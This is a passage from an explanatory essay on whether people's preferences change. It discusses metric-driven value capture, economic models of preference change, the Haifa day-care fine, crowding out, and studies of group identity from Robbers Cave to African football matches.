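| **Ruth: a proxy under review** | Takes up swimming, which earns no steps | Keeps walking only if it does her good |
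| **Owen: a temporary end** | Plays on unless the pain spoils the fun | Forgets his total |
| **Meg: a captured value** | Keeps walking | Still cancels dinner to reach 12,000 |

Meg differs from Ruth in what she does about her knees, and from Owen in what she does when the contest ends. Asking Meg what she values may not help, because she may sincerely answer "health". Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where a person describes their values as before but uses the score to decide whether they are living up to them. He has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten about that goal. Ruth could therefore become like Meg without noticing.

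Even if Meg keeps counting steps, they may not have become a final end for her. If her insurer gives a discount for 12,000 steps, she may be following that incentive, and we can't infer much from her behaviour until the discount stops. She may wrongly believe that walking is good for sore knees, in which case a doctor could change her mind. Or she may just have a habit of walking. Someone could test for that by giving her a counter that also credits cycling. If she wants the score, she will cycle whenever that earns more. If she still pursues the score after all these checks, she very probably wants it for itself. Nobody has run similar checks on the law school applicants.

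### Accountability, rewards and borrowed values

Defenders of metrics can point out that the old system had drawbacks too. An applicant who knew no lawyers and could not afford to visit ten campuses had little to go on, and a school with a fine mission statement could teach badly for years without outsiders noticing. Nguyen accepts that shared measures are sometimes worth their drawbacks. His examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, which people do better with one clear target. He proposes "value federalism", named by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would set some values together on a large scale and others, such as what they want from exercise or music, individually or within their communities.

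This answers only part of the objection. Accountability doesn't require value capture, because a dean can report the figures and answer for them without valuing them for their own sake. But the law schools dropped their missions because of the rewards attached to the ranking, and they would have done so even if no dean had come to value the figures that way. People who design a measure for accountability still have to worry about what it leaves out.

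Sceptics may also suspect that people follow scores only for what the scores bring. Nguyen agrees that this is true of the schools. For the applicants and the governments, the remaining possible benefits are mostly forms of esteem, and his cases cannot show whether people want a high rank for itself or for the admiration that comes with it. Experiments that offer people only rank are better suited to separating these motives.

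A third objection is that everyone gets their values from other people, so a value from an institution is no less their own than one from a parent. Nguyen agrees that values have social origins. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved exactly what she loved. He worries that people, by contrast, adopt metrics unchanged. He compares accepting a metric to agreeing to a phone's licence terms, which people can only accept or reject as a whole. He had once tried to argue that value capture violates autonomy, but he abandoned that argument because feminist philosophers had shown how much even autonomous people owe to others.

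He now argues that people live better with values they have adjusted to themselves. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home restored. But he says other climbers flourish when they follow the difficulty scale, and he grants that a captured person can be energetic and wholehearted. His experience shows that a standard goal can suit someone badly, which is a good reason to review such goals. It does not show that most people who adopt one unchanged are worse off, and it is unclear how to judge this when the goal has changed what they count as a good life.

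Nguyen brought these ideas to a wider audience in *The Score*, published in January 2026. The book opens with his own career. According to 99% Invisible, a podcast that featured the book, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy departments and journals, but everyone around him talked about them, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them. After ten years he was so bored by his own work that he nearly left the profession. He then ignored the rankings and wrote about what interested him. If this account is right, a person can give up a captured value while the rewards for keeping it remain.

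The book's subtitle, *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, suggests that it will teach readers how to do this. In *Book Review*, on the site Board Game Beat, W. Eric Martin (2026) points out that Nguyen admits near the end, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." Martin also complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other things. This complaint has some merit, because a job or a law degree has consequences that a board game lacks. People may keep playing somebody else's game because they need the salary, and reflecting on their values won't change that.

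## Can a fixed utility function explain every change of taste?

Meg began counting steps for her health and ended up counting them for their own sake. Her wants seem to have changed, but an economist can still describe her with a fixed utility function, as long as the function covers her past as well as her present options. The same method can describe any change of taste, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence for or against fixed preferences.

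### One function for every history

Suppose a person's ranking of options depends on what has happened to them so far, their history *h*. A modeller who thinks that tastes change can write a separate utility function for each history, *U*ₕ(*x*), where *x* is an option. A modeller who prefers fixed tastes can define a single function, *U*(*x*, *h*), that equals *U*ₕ(*x*) whenever the history is *h*. Both modellers predict the same choices, but the second describes a change of taste as a change in *h* rather than in the utility function.

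For the supporter with the free season ticket, *h* is the number of matches he has attended, *n*. A win was worth £10 to him at first and each match adds £2, so if his team has an even chance of winning, the next match is worth half of 10 + 2*n*, or 5 + *n*. He will pay £20 for a ticket once he has attended more than 15 matches. One economist may say that the free tickets changed his taste for winning. Another may say that his taste never changed, because it always made a win worth more after more matches, but both will forecast the same ticket sales at every price.

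Jacobs points out that economists can reconcile any sequence of choices with stable preferences after the fact, because something in a person's circumstances has always changed between one choice and the next. If they cannot find a relevant change, they can assume one that nobody observed. Stigler and Becker had made much the same complaint about explanations based on changing tastes.

The model can be tested if *h* is measured separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. Anyone can count matches, so the supporter's function makes a prediction that could prove false, namely that a man who has attended ten free matches will not pay £20 for a ticket and a man who has attended 16 will. If *h* were instead his "attachment to the club", and buying a ticket were the only sign of attachment, he would count as attached if he bought one and unattached if he did not, so neither choice could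 contradict the model.

Besides measuring history, the modeller has to say in advance how it matters, such as £2 a match, and apply the same rule to later matches or to other supporters. Nobody has the same history twice, so if *U* can vary with *h* in any way at all, the modeller can treat any surprising purchase as new information about the function at that point.

A fixed function has further implications if the supporter knows what it is. Suppose he gets no free tickets but realises that each match will make the next one more enjoyable. He would lose £15 on the first match and £14 on the second, and break even on the sixteenth. Over 31 matches his gains and losses would cancel out, so if he expects to attend more than that and does not mind waiting, he should start buying tickets at once. If he does not foresee that his enjoyment will grow, he will stay at home. Economists have looked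 for this foresight in smokers and smartphone users, but its absence does not prove that tastes change, because a person may have a fixed function without understanding it.

### What stays the same when preferences change

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose a model in which preferences change in a regular way. An option has many properties, and only some of them motivate a given person at a given time. The person compares options only by those properties. A "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties, stays the same throughout.

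In their example, someone is choosing among four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Her weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness motivates her, she prefers the sweet one, although she has learned nothing new about either cake. Dietrich and List mention a similar change in a person who used to enjoy rich food but, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether food is healthy.

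The same idea applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If a player comes to care about his partner's earnings as much as his own, the weight *w* he gives them rises from 0 to 1 and he switches to cooperating. A change of setting alone may be enough to cause this shift.

If economists could choose the motivating properties to suit each decision, this model would explain no more than an unmeasured history would. Dietrich and List therefore ask anyone who uses it to state which properties can motivate a person, which observable situations make those properties matter, and how the person weighs them. The model also has a testable implication. If health starts to matter to the cake eater and nothing else changes, her ranking of two unhealthy cakes should stay the same, because neither cake is healthy.

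Dietrich and List argue that new information cannot explain all such changes. People keep what they learn, so learning does not easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as the setting changes. It also does not explain why a man fighting alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects to want wine once inside. But they concede that a defender of fixed preferences could accept their whole model by saying that the woman's real preferences are over cakes as she perceives them. Her perception would then change while her preferences stayed fixed. They think psychologists may have to decide which description is better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has compared the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in which people rank lists of properties.

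*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) classifies explanations by what they allow to change. In the most restrictive model, only information changes, as when the supporter hears that his team has signed a better goalkeeper. A broader model also allows his prior beliefs to change, so he might become more hopeful without learning any particular fact. Only the most general model allows his fundamental desires to change, so he might come to care more about winning. Becker's thesis rules out this last kind of change because it holds that tastes are fixed.

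In Bradley's and in Dietrich and List's models, changes in desire happen to people. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose instead that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. In the version that Bernheim and colleagues analyse in an appendix, a person with worldview α picks a new one, α′, to maximise

(1 − λ)*U*(α′, *z*(α′)) + λ*U*(α, *z*(α′))

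where *z*(α′) is what they will do once they hold the new worldview. They judge that future partly by the new worldview and partly, with weight λ, by the one they hold now. The weight depends on a trait that Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

A clerk who lives for his career, which has stalled, rates his life at 4. If he came to live for his family, he would go home early and rate that life at 10, but by his present standards he rates it at only 1. If λ is the weight he gives his present standards, switching is worth 10(1 − λ) + λ, or 10 − 9λ, which is more than 4 when λ is below two thirds. A more rigid clerk, with λ above two thirds, will stay as he is even with the same opportunities.

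This model replaces a fixed taste with a fixed rule for choosing tastes, so economists can test it against the clerk's decision to change only if they first measure his worldview and flexibility. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which reviews theories of preference change, notes that neither this approach nor Dietrich and List's had been tested.

### The day-care centres in Haifa

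A field experiment from 1998 shows how hard it is to tell a change in wants from a change in beliefs. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait, but the contract set no penalty.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed behind. After twelve weeks the centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

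| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres that introduced a fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres that did not** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended, though even in the last weeks only about one pick-up in nine was late. If nothing else had changed, the fine should have reduced lateness, and cancelling it should have returned lateness to its original level.

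CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* says the experiment showed that social preferences may be very sensitive to past experience. Gneezy and Rustichini drew a weaker conclusion. They offered two main explanations and wrote that their data and the available theory could not refute either.

One explanation is that parents learned from the fine what the owner would do if they were often late. Before the fine, as far as they knew, she might have excluded their child. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which a strict owner can exclude a child and a mild one can only impose a fine. Parents who do not know which kind they face limit their lateness so that neither kind finds it worthwhile to act. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild, and parents remember this after she withdraws the fine. In this game the parents are entirely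 selfish and their preferences never change.

Alternatively, the fine may have changed what lateness meant. Parents may have seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended. The teacher's extra time was then free again, so the old restraint should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They acknowledged that using three norms to explain three facts may not look like good method.

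We cannot tell which of these explanations is right by counting late parents. Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a father. He believes that each late arrival carries a one-in-fifty chance of exclusion, which he would pay 1,000 shekels to avoid. Lateness has an expected cost of 20 shekels, so he comes on time. The notice convinces him that the 10-shekel fine is the worst that can happen, so the cost drops to 10 and he comes late. After the fine ends, the cost drops to zero. Suppose instead that he never feared exclusion but felt guilt that he would have paid 20 shekels to avoid, and that the fine removed this guilt for good. The cost of lateness is again 20, then 10, then zero, so he behaves the same way in both cases.

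Another possible explanation is that each parent's punctuality depends on that of the other parents. If a teacher has to stay for one child anyway, a second late parent adds little to the burden, so each parent may have good reason to do what the others do. The fine may then have shifted the centres from a pattern of punctuality to one of lateness.

### Separating the explanations

In a new experiment, researchers could tell parents at some centres, before any fine is introduced, that the owner will never exclude a child for lateness. If fear of exclusion had been keeping parents punctual, lateness should rise at once at those centres, and a later fine should then reduce it. If guilt had, lateness should stay low until a fine makes it something parents can pay for. Researchers could also follow families who move to a centre with a different owner. What parents learned about the old owner's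 mildness should matter less there, but a lasting change in how they feel about keeping a teacher waiting should still affect their behaviour.

Nobody has run quite this experiment, but Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, came close to testing the second explanation. They paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The contract set no charge for a breach, a low charge, or a charge proportional to the extra work, and any charge went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three cases, but charges made participants who cared about others less likely to do the task and made those who were more selfish more likely to do it.

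In another version, the charge went to the experimenter, so participants could not see it as payment to their partner for the extra work. Those who cared about others now complied more than without a charge. Because the contracts stated the charge, fear of an unknown penalty is an unlikely explanation. This supports the idea that a fine can turn an obligation into a purchase, at least while the fine is in force. It doesn't explain why lateness in Haifa stayed high for four weeks after the fine was removed.

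Fines for late parents have worked elsewhere. In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The charge rose with income and the length of the delay, and the town kept the power to exclude children.

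Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved the parents' moral motives, but the learning explanation also fits the result, because the parents in Asnières knew they could face something worse than a fine. A larger, graduated charge might also have worked as a higher price. In online surveys from 2020, people who imagined a day-care centre like those in Haifa also said a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. But parents may behave differently when a real teacher is waiting.

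### When payment weakens other motives

Haifa is the best-known case of what economists call crowding out, in which a fine or payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. The results often contradicted economists' usual assumption that incentives simply add to people's moral and social motives. Crowding out was common, but about three in ten of the experiments showed crowding in, where an incentive strengthened the other motives.

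In one experiment, Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a shared fund. A student who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units, but the average contribution was 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. With a large bonus, such a student would have contributed 50, and the average was 53. Generosity therefore added 12 units without a bonus but only 3 with a large one. Because the large bonus still raised contributions, an organiser who looked only at the total would not have noticed the fall in generosity.

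Juan Camilo Cárdenas found the opposite among Colombian villagers in a game about a shared natural resource. They took 44 per cent less than the amount that would have earned them the most money when there was no fine, and 55 per cent less when there was a small fine, so the fine strengthened their restraint.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe three ways an incentive can weaken other motives while it is in place. People may infer that whoever introduced it is greedy or distrustful, see the situation as a market, or feel controlled. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call these preferences "state-dependent" because the other motives return when the incentive is removed. They use their own diet to show how this differs from a lasting change. Both ate much more pasta after moving to Italy, and what they eat back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show whether their tastes had changed. This is the persistence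 test again, though someone who had become good at cooking pasta in Italy might keep eating it at home even if their tastes had not changed.

By this standard, most of the evidence for crowding out does not show that preferences have changed. Only 18 per cent of the experiments suggested that people had learned new preferences, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that other explanations were generally possible even when an effect outlasted the incentive. They also chose games in which generosity could matter, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often payments crowd out other motives in ordinary markets.

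During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested whether payments would increase vaccination, a decision with serious consequences. In Sweden, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first dose, which raised the share vaccinated from about 72 to 76 per cent. In Contra Costa County, California, Tom Chang and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to people who were still unvaccinated months after vaccines became available, and found no overall increase. The second group may have included more people with firm objections, so the difference does not necessarily mean that payment undermined anyone's sense of duty.

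A follow-up to the Swedish trial comes closer to testing for a lasting change. Florian Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found no sign that payment for the first dose made people less likely to get later doses without payment. If the payment had turned vaccination into something people did only for money, as the fine in Haifa may have done to punctuality, uptake of later doses should have been lower. One small payment did not have that effect, although years of payments might.

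### Evidence for a change in taste

The Haifa parents' lateness meets one condition for a change in preferences, since it outlasted the fine. The evidence would be stronger if they were also late in other settings, such as a music lesson where the teacher had never charged for lateness. Even then, the cause might be a new belief that people who work with children rarely punish parents. Researchers could rule this out by giving the same written rules to parents who had faced the fine and parents who had not, checking that both groups believed the rules, and comparing how punctual they were.

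They would also have to compare the parents' circumstances. A mother who got used to collecting her son at twenty past four may have taken on a later meeting at work, so being on time is harder for her now than it was in January. If differences in beliefs, schedules and skills accounted for all the extra lateness, the case for fixed tastes would be much stronger. If parents with the same beliefs and working hours were still later because they had once faced a fine, the better explanation would be that they had come to mind less about keeping a teacher waiting.

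Asking people why their behavior changed would help only a little. Jacobs notes that people who like to think of themselves as consistent may blame their circumstances for what is really a change in preference. Economists also cannot test whether preferences are stable without assuming that people choose consistently. Without that assumption, a parent who is late one week and punctual the next may have changed her mind twice or may just be choosing erratically.

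A defender of fixed tastes could still include "has faced a fine" in *h* and say that the parents' utility function never changed. The two sides would then agree about everything the owner of a day-care centre needs to know, including that cancelling the fine will not make the parents punctual again.

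## Do invented groups and nations change what people want?

As with the fine in Haifa, studies of groups can leave it unclear whether people's preferences or their beliefs have changed. They also raise a third possibility, because most people belong to several groups at once, and an event can bring one group to mind without making them care more about it. Psychologists call a loyalty salient when it is on someone's mind and affecting what they do.

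Suppose a researcher asks a woman in Ghana whether she feels more attached to her country or to her ethnic group. In May she chooses her ethnic group. In June, a few days after the national team has won an important match, she chooses Ghana. The match may only have reminded her of a loyalty she already had, in which case her answer should drift back as she forgets about it. Or seeing players from several ethnic groups win together may have convinced her that people from other groups are more reliable than she thought, which is a change of belief. Or she may have come to care more about Ghana, in which case she should still choose it the following year, even after a bad season and whatever she then thinks of people from other groups.

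### Eagles and Rattlers

In the summer of 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took two groups of boys aged 11 and 12 to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* tells the story from Sherif's letters and field notes. The researchers picked boys who were as alike as possible: white, Protestant, healthy and middle class, with average marks at school. They divided the boys beforehand, and at first neither group knew the other was there. The boys in each group hiked, swam and cooked together, and the groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers.

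The researchers, posing as camp staff, then set the groups against each other in baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with pocket knives for the winners. The boys traded insults and raided each other's cabins. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the Rattlers stole a pair of jeans from the Eagles' leader, painted a threat on them and carried them as a flag.

Shared meals and a film did not calm the boys. They made peace only after the researchers staged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a stalled truck with their food inside. By the end, most had friends in the other group. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues published the results in the book *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), and the camp became the standard demonstration that groups turn hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have.

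Staff did a lot to cause this. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) draws on interviews with former campers and researchers. Sherif had told staff to keep a professional distance, but they adjusted scores to increase the rivalry and supplied the matches for the flag-burning. O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, had looked for athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. He also told Perry that staff let the Eagles win the tournament because some of the team were already homesick and might have left if they had lost.

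Harvey was trying to avoid a repeat of the previous year. At a camp in New York State in 1953, the researchers had let the boys make friends and then split the friends between two teams. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism. When the winners of one game congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called them "soft". Staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one team would blame the other. Then a boy found a notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the adults expected them to fight, and Sherif ended the study early. According to Bazar, he at first admitted that the boys had seen through it but later blamed "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment". At the earliest camp, in Connecticut in 1949, the researchers had produced hostility but never managed to end it, so the sequence in the textbooks happened in only one of three attempts.

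The study still has some value despite the staging, because real clubs and armies also have adults who keep score and reward aggression, and a contrived contest can show what such adults are able to produce. But the staging undermines the idea that competition alone was responsible, since the boys could see what the staff allowed and perhaps what the staff wanted. One former camper told Perry that he and others had smashed an old piano with bricks and that nobody came to stop them.

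The experiment also doesn't clearly show that the boys acquired a new preference. The Rattlers had reasons to hate the Eagles, who were competing with them for knives, had burned their flag, and seemed likely to raid them again. Once the tasks changed, most of the hostility disappeared within days. Sherif's team did not check whether being a Rattler still mattered to the boys after they went home. When two of the Rattlers, Bill Snipes and Ovis Smith, met in 2013 for the first time in 59 years, neither remembered much about the camp.

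### Points for strangers

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how much of this would remain without the contest, contact and history of raids. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*, he and his colleagues asked boys of 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which group he was in, supposedly based on his answers but in fact assigned at random. The boys never learned who else was in their group. Their only task was to divide money between pairs of other participants, identified only by code number and group, and they could not give any to themselves.

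Suppose that one page of the booklet offers these choices:

| | Member of own group | Member of other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 7 | 1 |
| **Option B** | 13 | 13 |
| **Option C** | 19 | 25 |

A boy who wants as much as possible for his own group will pick C, which also gives the two recipients the most in total, and one who wants equality will pick B. Option A gives the member of the boy's own group 12 points fewer than C, and its only advantage is that this member finishes ahead of the other recipient.

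Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that fairness influenced many choices. But when participants favoured their own group, they cared more about the size of its lead than about how much it got, and they gave up larger gains to secure a lead, even when the experimenters told them the groups were random. In a later study by Turner and Brown, children divided payments large enough to matter to them. They too accepted less money for their own group to stay ahead, and they were less fair to a group whose performance they could compare with their own.

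Tajfel and Turner's explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, that they see their groups as part of who they are, and that a group looks good only by comparison with another. On this explanation, the boys already wanted self-esteem when they arrived, and the experimenter gave them another way to get it. A lead over the Kandinsky group was therefore an instrumental end, even though the experiment had created that target entirely.

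Critics suspected that participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answer that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who guessed it did not always act on it. They add that a hint from the experimenter could just as well have led participants to divide the money fairly, or to work together to get as much of it as they could from the experimenters. If people take such a hint as a cue to compete, we still need to explain why groups compete so easily.

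This defends the finding well but makes it less useful as evidence that groups create wants. If people already habitually compete for whatever group they are in, the label triggers the habit rather than creating it. Later research is consistent with this. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that favouritism grows when experimenters emphasise loyalty or competitiveness beforehand and shrinks when they emphasise equality. Americans showed more favouritism than Japanese participants in one comparison, and Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found it in all 20 countries they tested, though to very different degrees. People seem to arrive with the tendency already, and with local norms about how far to act on it.

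The economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li measured the effect in *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009). They grouped participants by their taste in paintings or at random, and estimated how much weight people gave to another player's earnings, much like the weight *w* in the loyal player's payoffs. They let this weight depend on who was ahead. Being charitable means giving positive weight to the other's earnings when ahead, and being envious means giving them negative weight when behind. Participants were 47 per cent more charitable and 93 per cent less envious towards members of their own group than towards outsiders.

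For example, a player who is ahead might give an outsider's earnings a weight of 0.32 and her own the remaining 0.68. She will then give up £1 only if the outsider gains more than about £2.13. If the other player belongs to her group, the weight rises by 47 per cent to 0.47, and the gain needs to be only about £1.13. When she moves last, beliefs about how the other player will respond cannot explain this difference, so she must value the outcomes differently. But Chen and Li measured these weights in the same session in which they formed the groups, so a label that mattered for only an hour could have produced their results.

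### Before and after the match

People have lived with national identities for much longer, and football matches let researchers see what a single shared event adds. In *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019) used the Afrobarometer, a set of surveys on political and social attitudes across Africa. They identified 69 official national-team matches played between 2002 and 2015 while interviews were under way. They compared people interviewed in the 15 days after a match with people in the same country and language group interviewed in the 15 days before it, covering more than 37,000 people in 25 countries. Survey teams plan their routes many months ahead, so whether an interview falls before or after a match is largely a matter of luck.

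Interviewers asked people whether they felt more strongly attached to their nationality or their ethnic group, if they had to choose. About one in seven put their ethnic group first. After a win, that share fell by 5.3 percentage points, or 37 per cent.

Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante revised their original figures in *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (2024), after other researchers pointed out mistakes. The data had the wrong date for one match and the wrong winner for another, Botswana against Mozambique in 2008. After both corrections, the fall after a win is 4.2 points, or 29 per cent. The table's estimates allow wins, draws and defeats to have separate effects, which makes the corrected figure for wins slightly larger. The table also includes wins in friendly matches, which the three economists analysed separately.

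| Change in the share who put their ethnic group first | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Win** | −5.3 points | −4.6 points |
| **Draw** | −2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| **Defeat** | 0.0 points | −1.6 points |
| **Win in a friendly** | +1.9 points | +1.9 points |

Correcting one date and one score reduces the estimate by a fifth, which shows that it rests on few matches. The survey has thousands of respondents but covers only about thirty wins, and everyone in a country experiences the same win. The researchers tested eleven attitudes, and when they adjust for this, the effect on ethnic identification estimated from the corrected data narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

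Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues explain the original contrast between wins and defeats with a familiar finding that sports fans treat a victory as their own and a defeat as somebody else's fault. A defeat would then neither strengthen nor weaken people's attachment to the nation. The corrected data support this contrast less well. The estimated fall is 3 points larger after a win than after other results, but the margin of error runs from about 8 points larger to 2 points smaller. Draws in particular may have much the same effect as wins.

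Winning a friendly had no detectable effect. Friendlies have little at stake and attract far less attention, so a whole country rarely shares the experience. Wins over traditional rivals had a much larger effect than other wins, though they account for under a tenth of the sample. Home and away wins had similar effects, so people did not need to be in the stadium to be affected.

People interviewed after a win were no more likely to trust the ruling party, approve of the president or expect the economy to improve. If the win had simply put them in a good mood, those answers would probably have changed too. They were, however, more likely to trust people from other ethnic groups, by 14 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the average. That question was included in only one round of the survey, so the estimate comes from about 8,000 people in a handful of countries.

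### What a win changes

Trust is partly a belief about how others will behave, and the researchers suggest that a mixed team acts as a role model by showing what different groups can achieve together. In the original data, wins by more ethnically diverse teams had larger effects. This pattern is no longer statistically significant in the corrected data, which removes the most direct support for the belief explanation.

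Salience fits the evidence better. In the survey, people compare two loyalties they already have, so a win could change which one they rank higher without strengthening either. In Shayo's model, for instance, a win would raise the nation's status and attract people to it without changing their underlying preferences. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues cite an experiment by Amanda Robinson in which making national identity more salient increased trust between ethnic groups. But they also cite an experiment in Kenya in which it did little to increase cooperation, and interviews with South Africans before and after their country hosted the 2010 World Cup, which showed no shift between national and ethnic identity.

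In the original data, the effect was, if anything, stronger several days after the match, whereas a mere reminder might be expected to fade within the 15 days. The results were similar with a window of 30 days, the longest period the surveys cover. But a win in an important competition can stay in the news for a month, with another match to look forward to, so respondents were still in the setting that had affected them.

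Longer comparisons exist, but other events could also explain the changes they show. In Mali, more than 30 per cent of people put their ethnic group first in 2002, and under 15 per cent did in 2013, when the national team finished third in the Africa Cup of Nations. The surveys were eleven years apart, so researchers cannot attribute the difference to football. To apply the persistence test, they would need to interview the same people again a year later, preferably after the team had dropped out of the news.

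### Qualifying by a single goal

Data on violence cover a longer period. Before each Africa Cup of Nations, teams play in qualifying groups, and often two or more can still qualify on the last day. In 2012, Mali failed to beat Liberia in its last match but still qualified by one goal, while Cape Verde and Zimbabwe did not qualify. Luck decides many such cases, so the researchers could compare countries that barely qualified with countries that barely missed out, from about six months before qualification to six months after. They had 109 cases between 1997 and 2015.

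Their published estimate was that violent incidents fell by about 9 per cent in the countries that qualified, compared with those that did not. An earlier version, summarised in NBER's *Pride in National Football Teams Can Ease Ethnic Tensions* (2018), put the fall at 18 per cent. The corrected figure is about 8 per cent.

That figure is disputed. Delpeyrou and Bertoli (2024), in a replication that shares the original title, *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, found that 41 of the 109 cases did not match the article's selection rules. When they applied the rules consistently, the evidence was much weaker, and several versions of the analysis showed no significant effect. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024), in a reply also called *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, answered that most of these supposed errors were different and better choices, and that their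 main results survived the proposed changes. But their correction removed six cases and added six others. In the corrected data, the fall is statistically significant in their preferred model but not in a model that counts incidents directly. The fall in ethnic violence alone is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

If the effect is real, it lasted longer than any the surveys could detect, since the drop in violence was about as large in the second three months as in the first. Violence fell in the countries that qualified, rather than rising in those that missed out. To check whether potential fighters were just busy watching the tournament, the researchers left out those weeks and found much the same effect. But few of the people surveyed take part in political violence, and those who do may have held back because their leaders saw a chance to negotiate or because they expected less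 support. The drop in violence is therefore little evidence of whether anyone's wants had changed.

### Violence at home and abroad

The same passions can do harm, as two studies cited by Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues show. David Card and Gordon Dahl (2011) found that when an American professional football team lost a game it was expected to win, violence in the home by men against their female partners rose by 10 per cent. It did not rise when people had expected the defeat. Munyo and Rossi found that unexpected defeats also led to more violent property crime, and unexpected victories to much less, though both effects were extremely short-lived.

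A supporter with no bet on the game loses nothing material when his team is beaten. Yet a defeat can set off violence against women who may have no interest in football, which shows how much some people care about a socially created goal. The violence doesn't show that the game gave these supporters a new preference, because they must already have cared about the team for the result to upset them. The difference between the effects of expected and unexpected defeats comes from what they believed before the game.

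National feeling may also affect relations with other countries. In *Nationalism and Conflict* (2017), Andrew Bertoli (not the Bertoli of the replication) compared countries that barely qualified for the World Cup with countries that barely missed it, and found that qualifying made conflict with other states more likely. This is compatible with the African results, since people who feel closer to their compatriots may feel further from everyone else. In the African surveys, the share of people who would dislike having foreigners as neighbours was about 2 points higher after a win, a tenth above the average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Still, a government that counted only the fighting inside its borders could overestimate how much national pride had reduced conflict overall.

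### Textbooks, barracks and a banned language

Governments usually try to create loyalty through schools and armies rather than football. People spend years in these institutions and then leave, so researchers can see which effects last.

China introduced new politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, in different provinces in different years. Davide Cantoni and colleagues used this timing in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books at school with those from the same province, often only a year older, who had used the old ones. Students who had used the new books had more favourable views of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. It had also wanted the books to change attitudes to the environment and to ethnic minorities, but the researchers found little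 effect on these.

These students had passed their exams and left school, so they no longer had marks to gain by repeating the textbook, and to that extent the change lasted. But much of the change was in their beliefs. A student who has read that officials answer to the public may trust them more without wanting anything different from a government, and she might change her mind after a bad experience with an official. The evidence on whether the students also behaved differently was mixed.

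Evidence from military service in Spain comes closer to showing a lasting change in loyalty. A lottery used to decide which region each conscript served in. In *Intergroup Contact and Nation Building* (2021), Julio Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues compared men sent to another region with men who served in their own. Years later, those who had served elsewhere felt more sympathy for the people of the region where they had served. Serving elsewhere also made men from regions with their own strong nationalist movements identify more with Spain.

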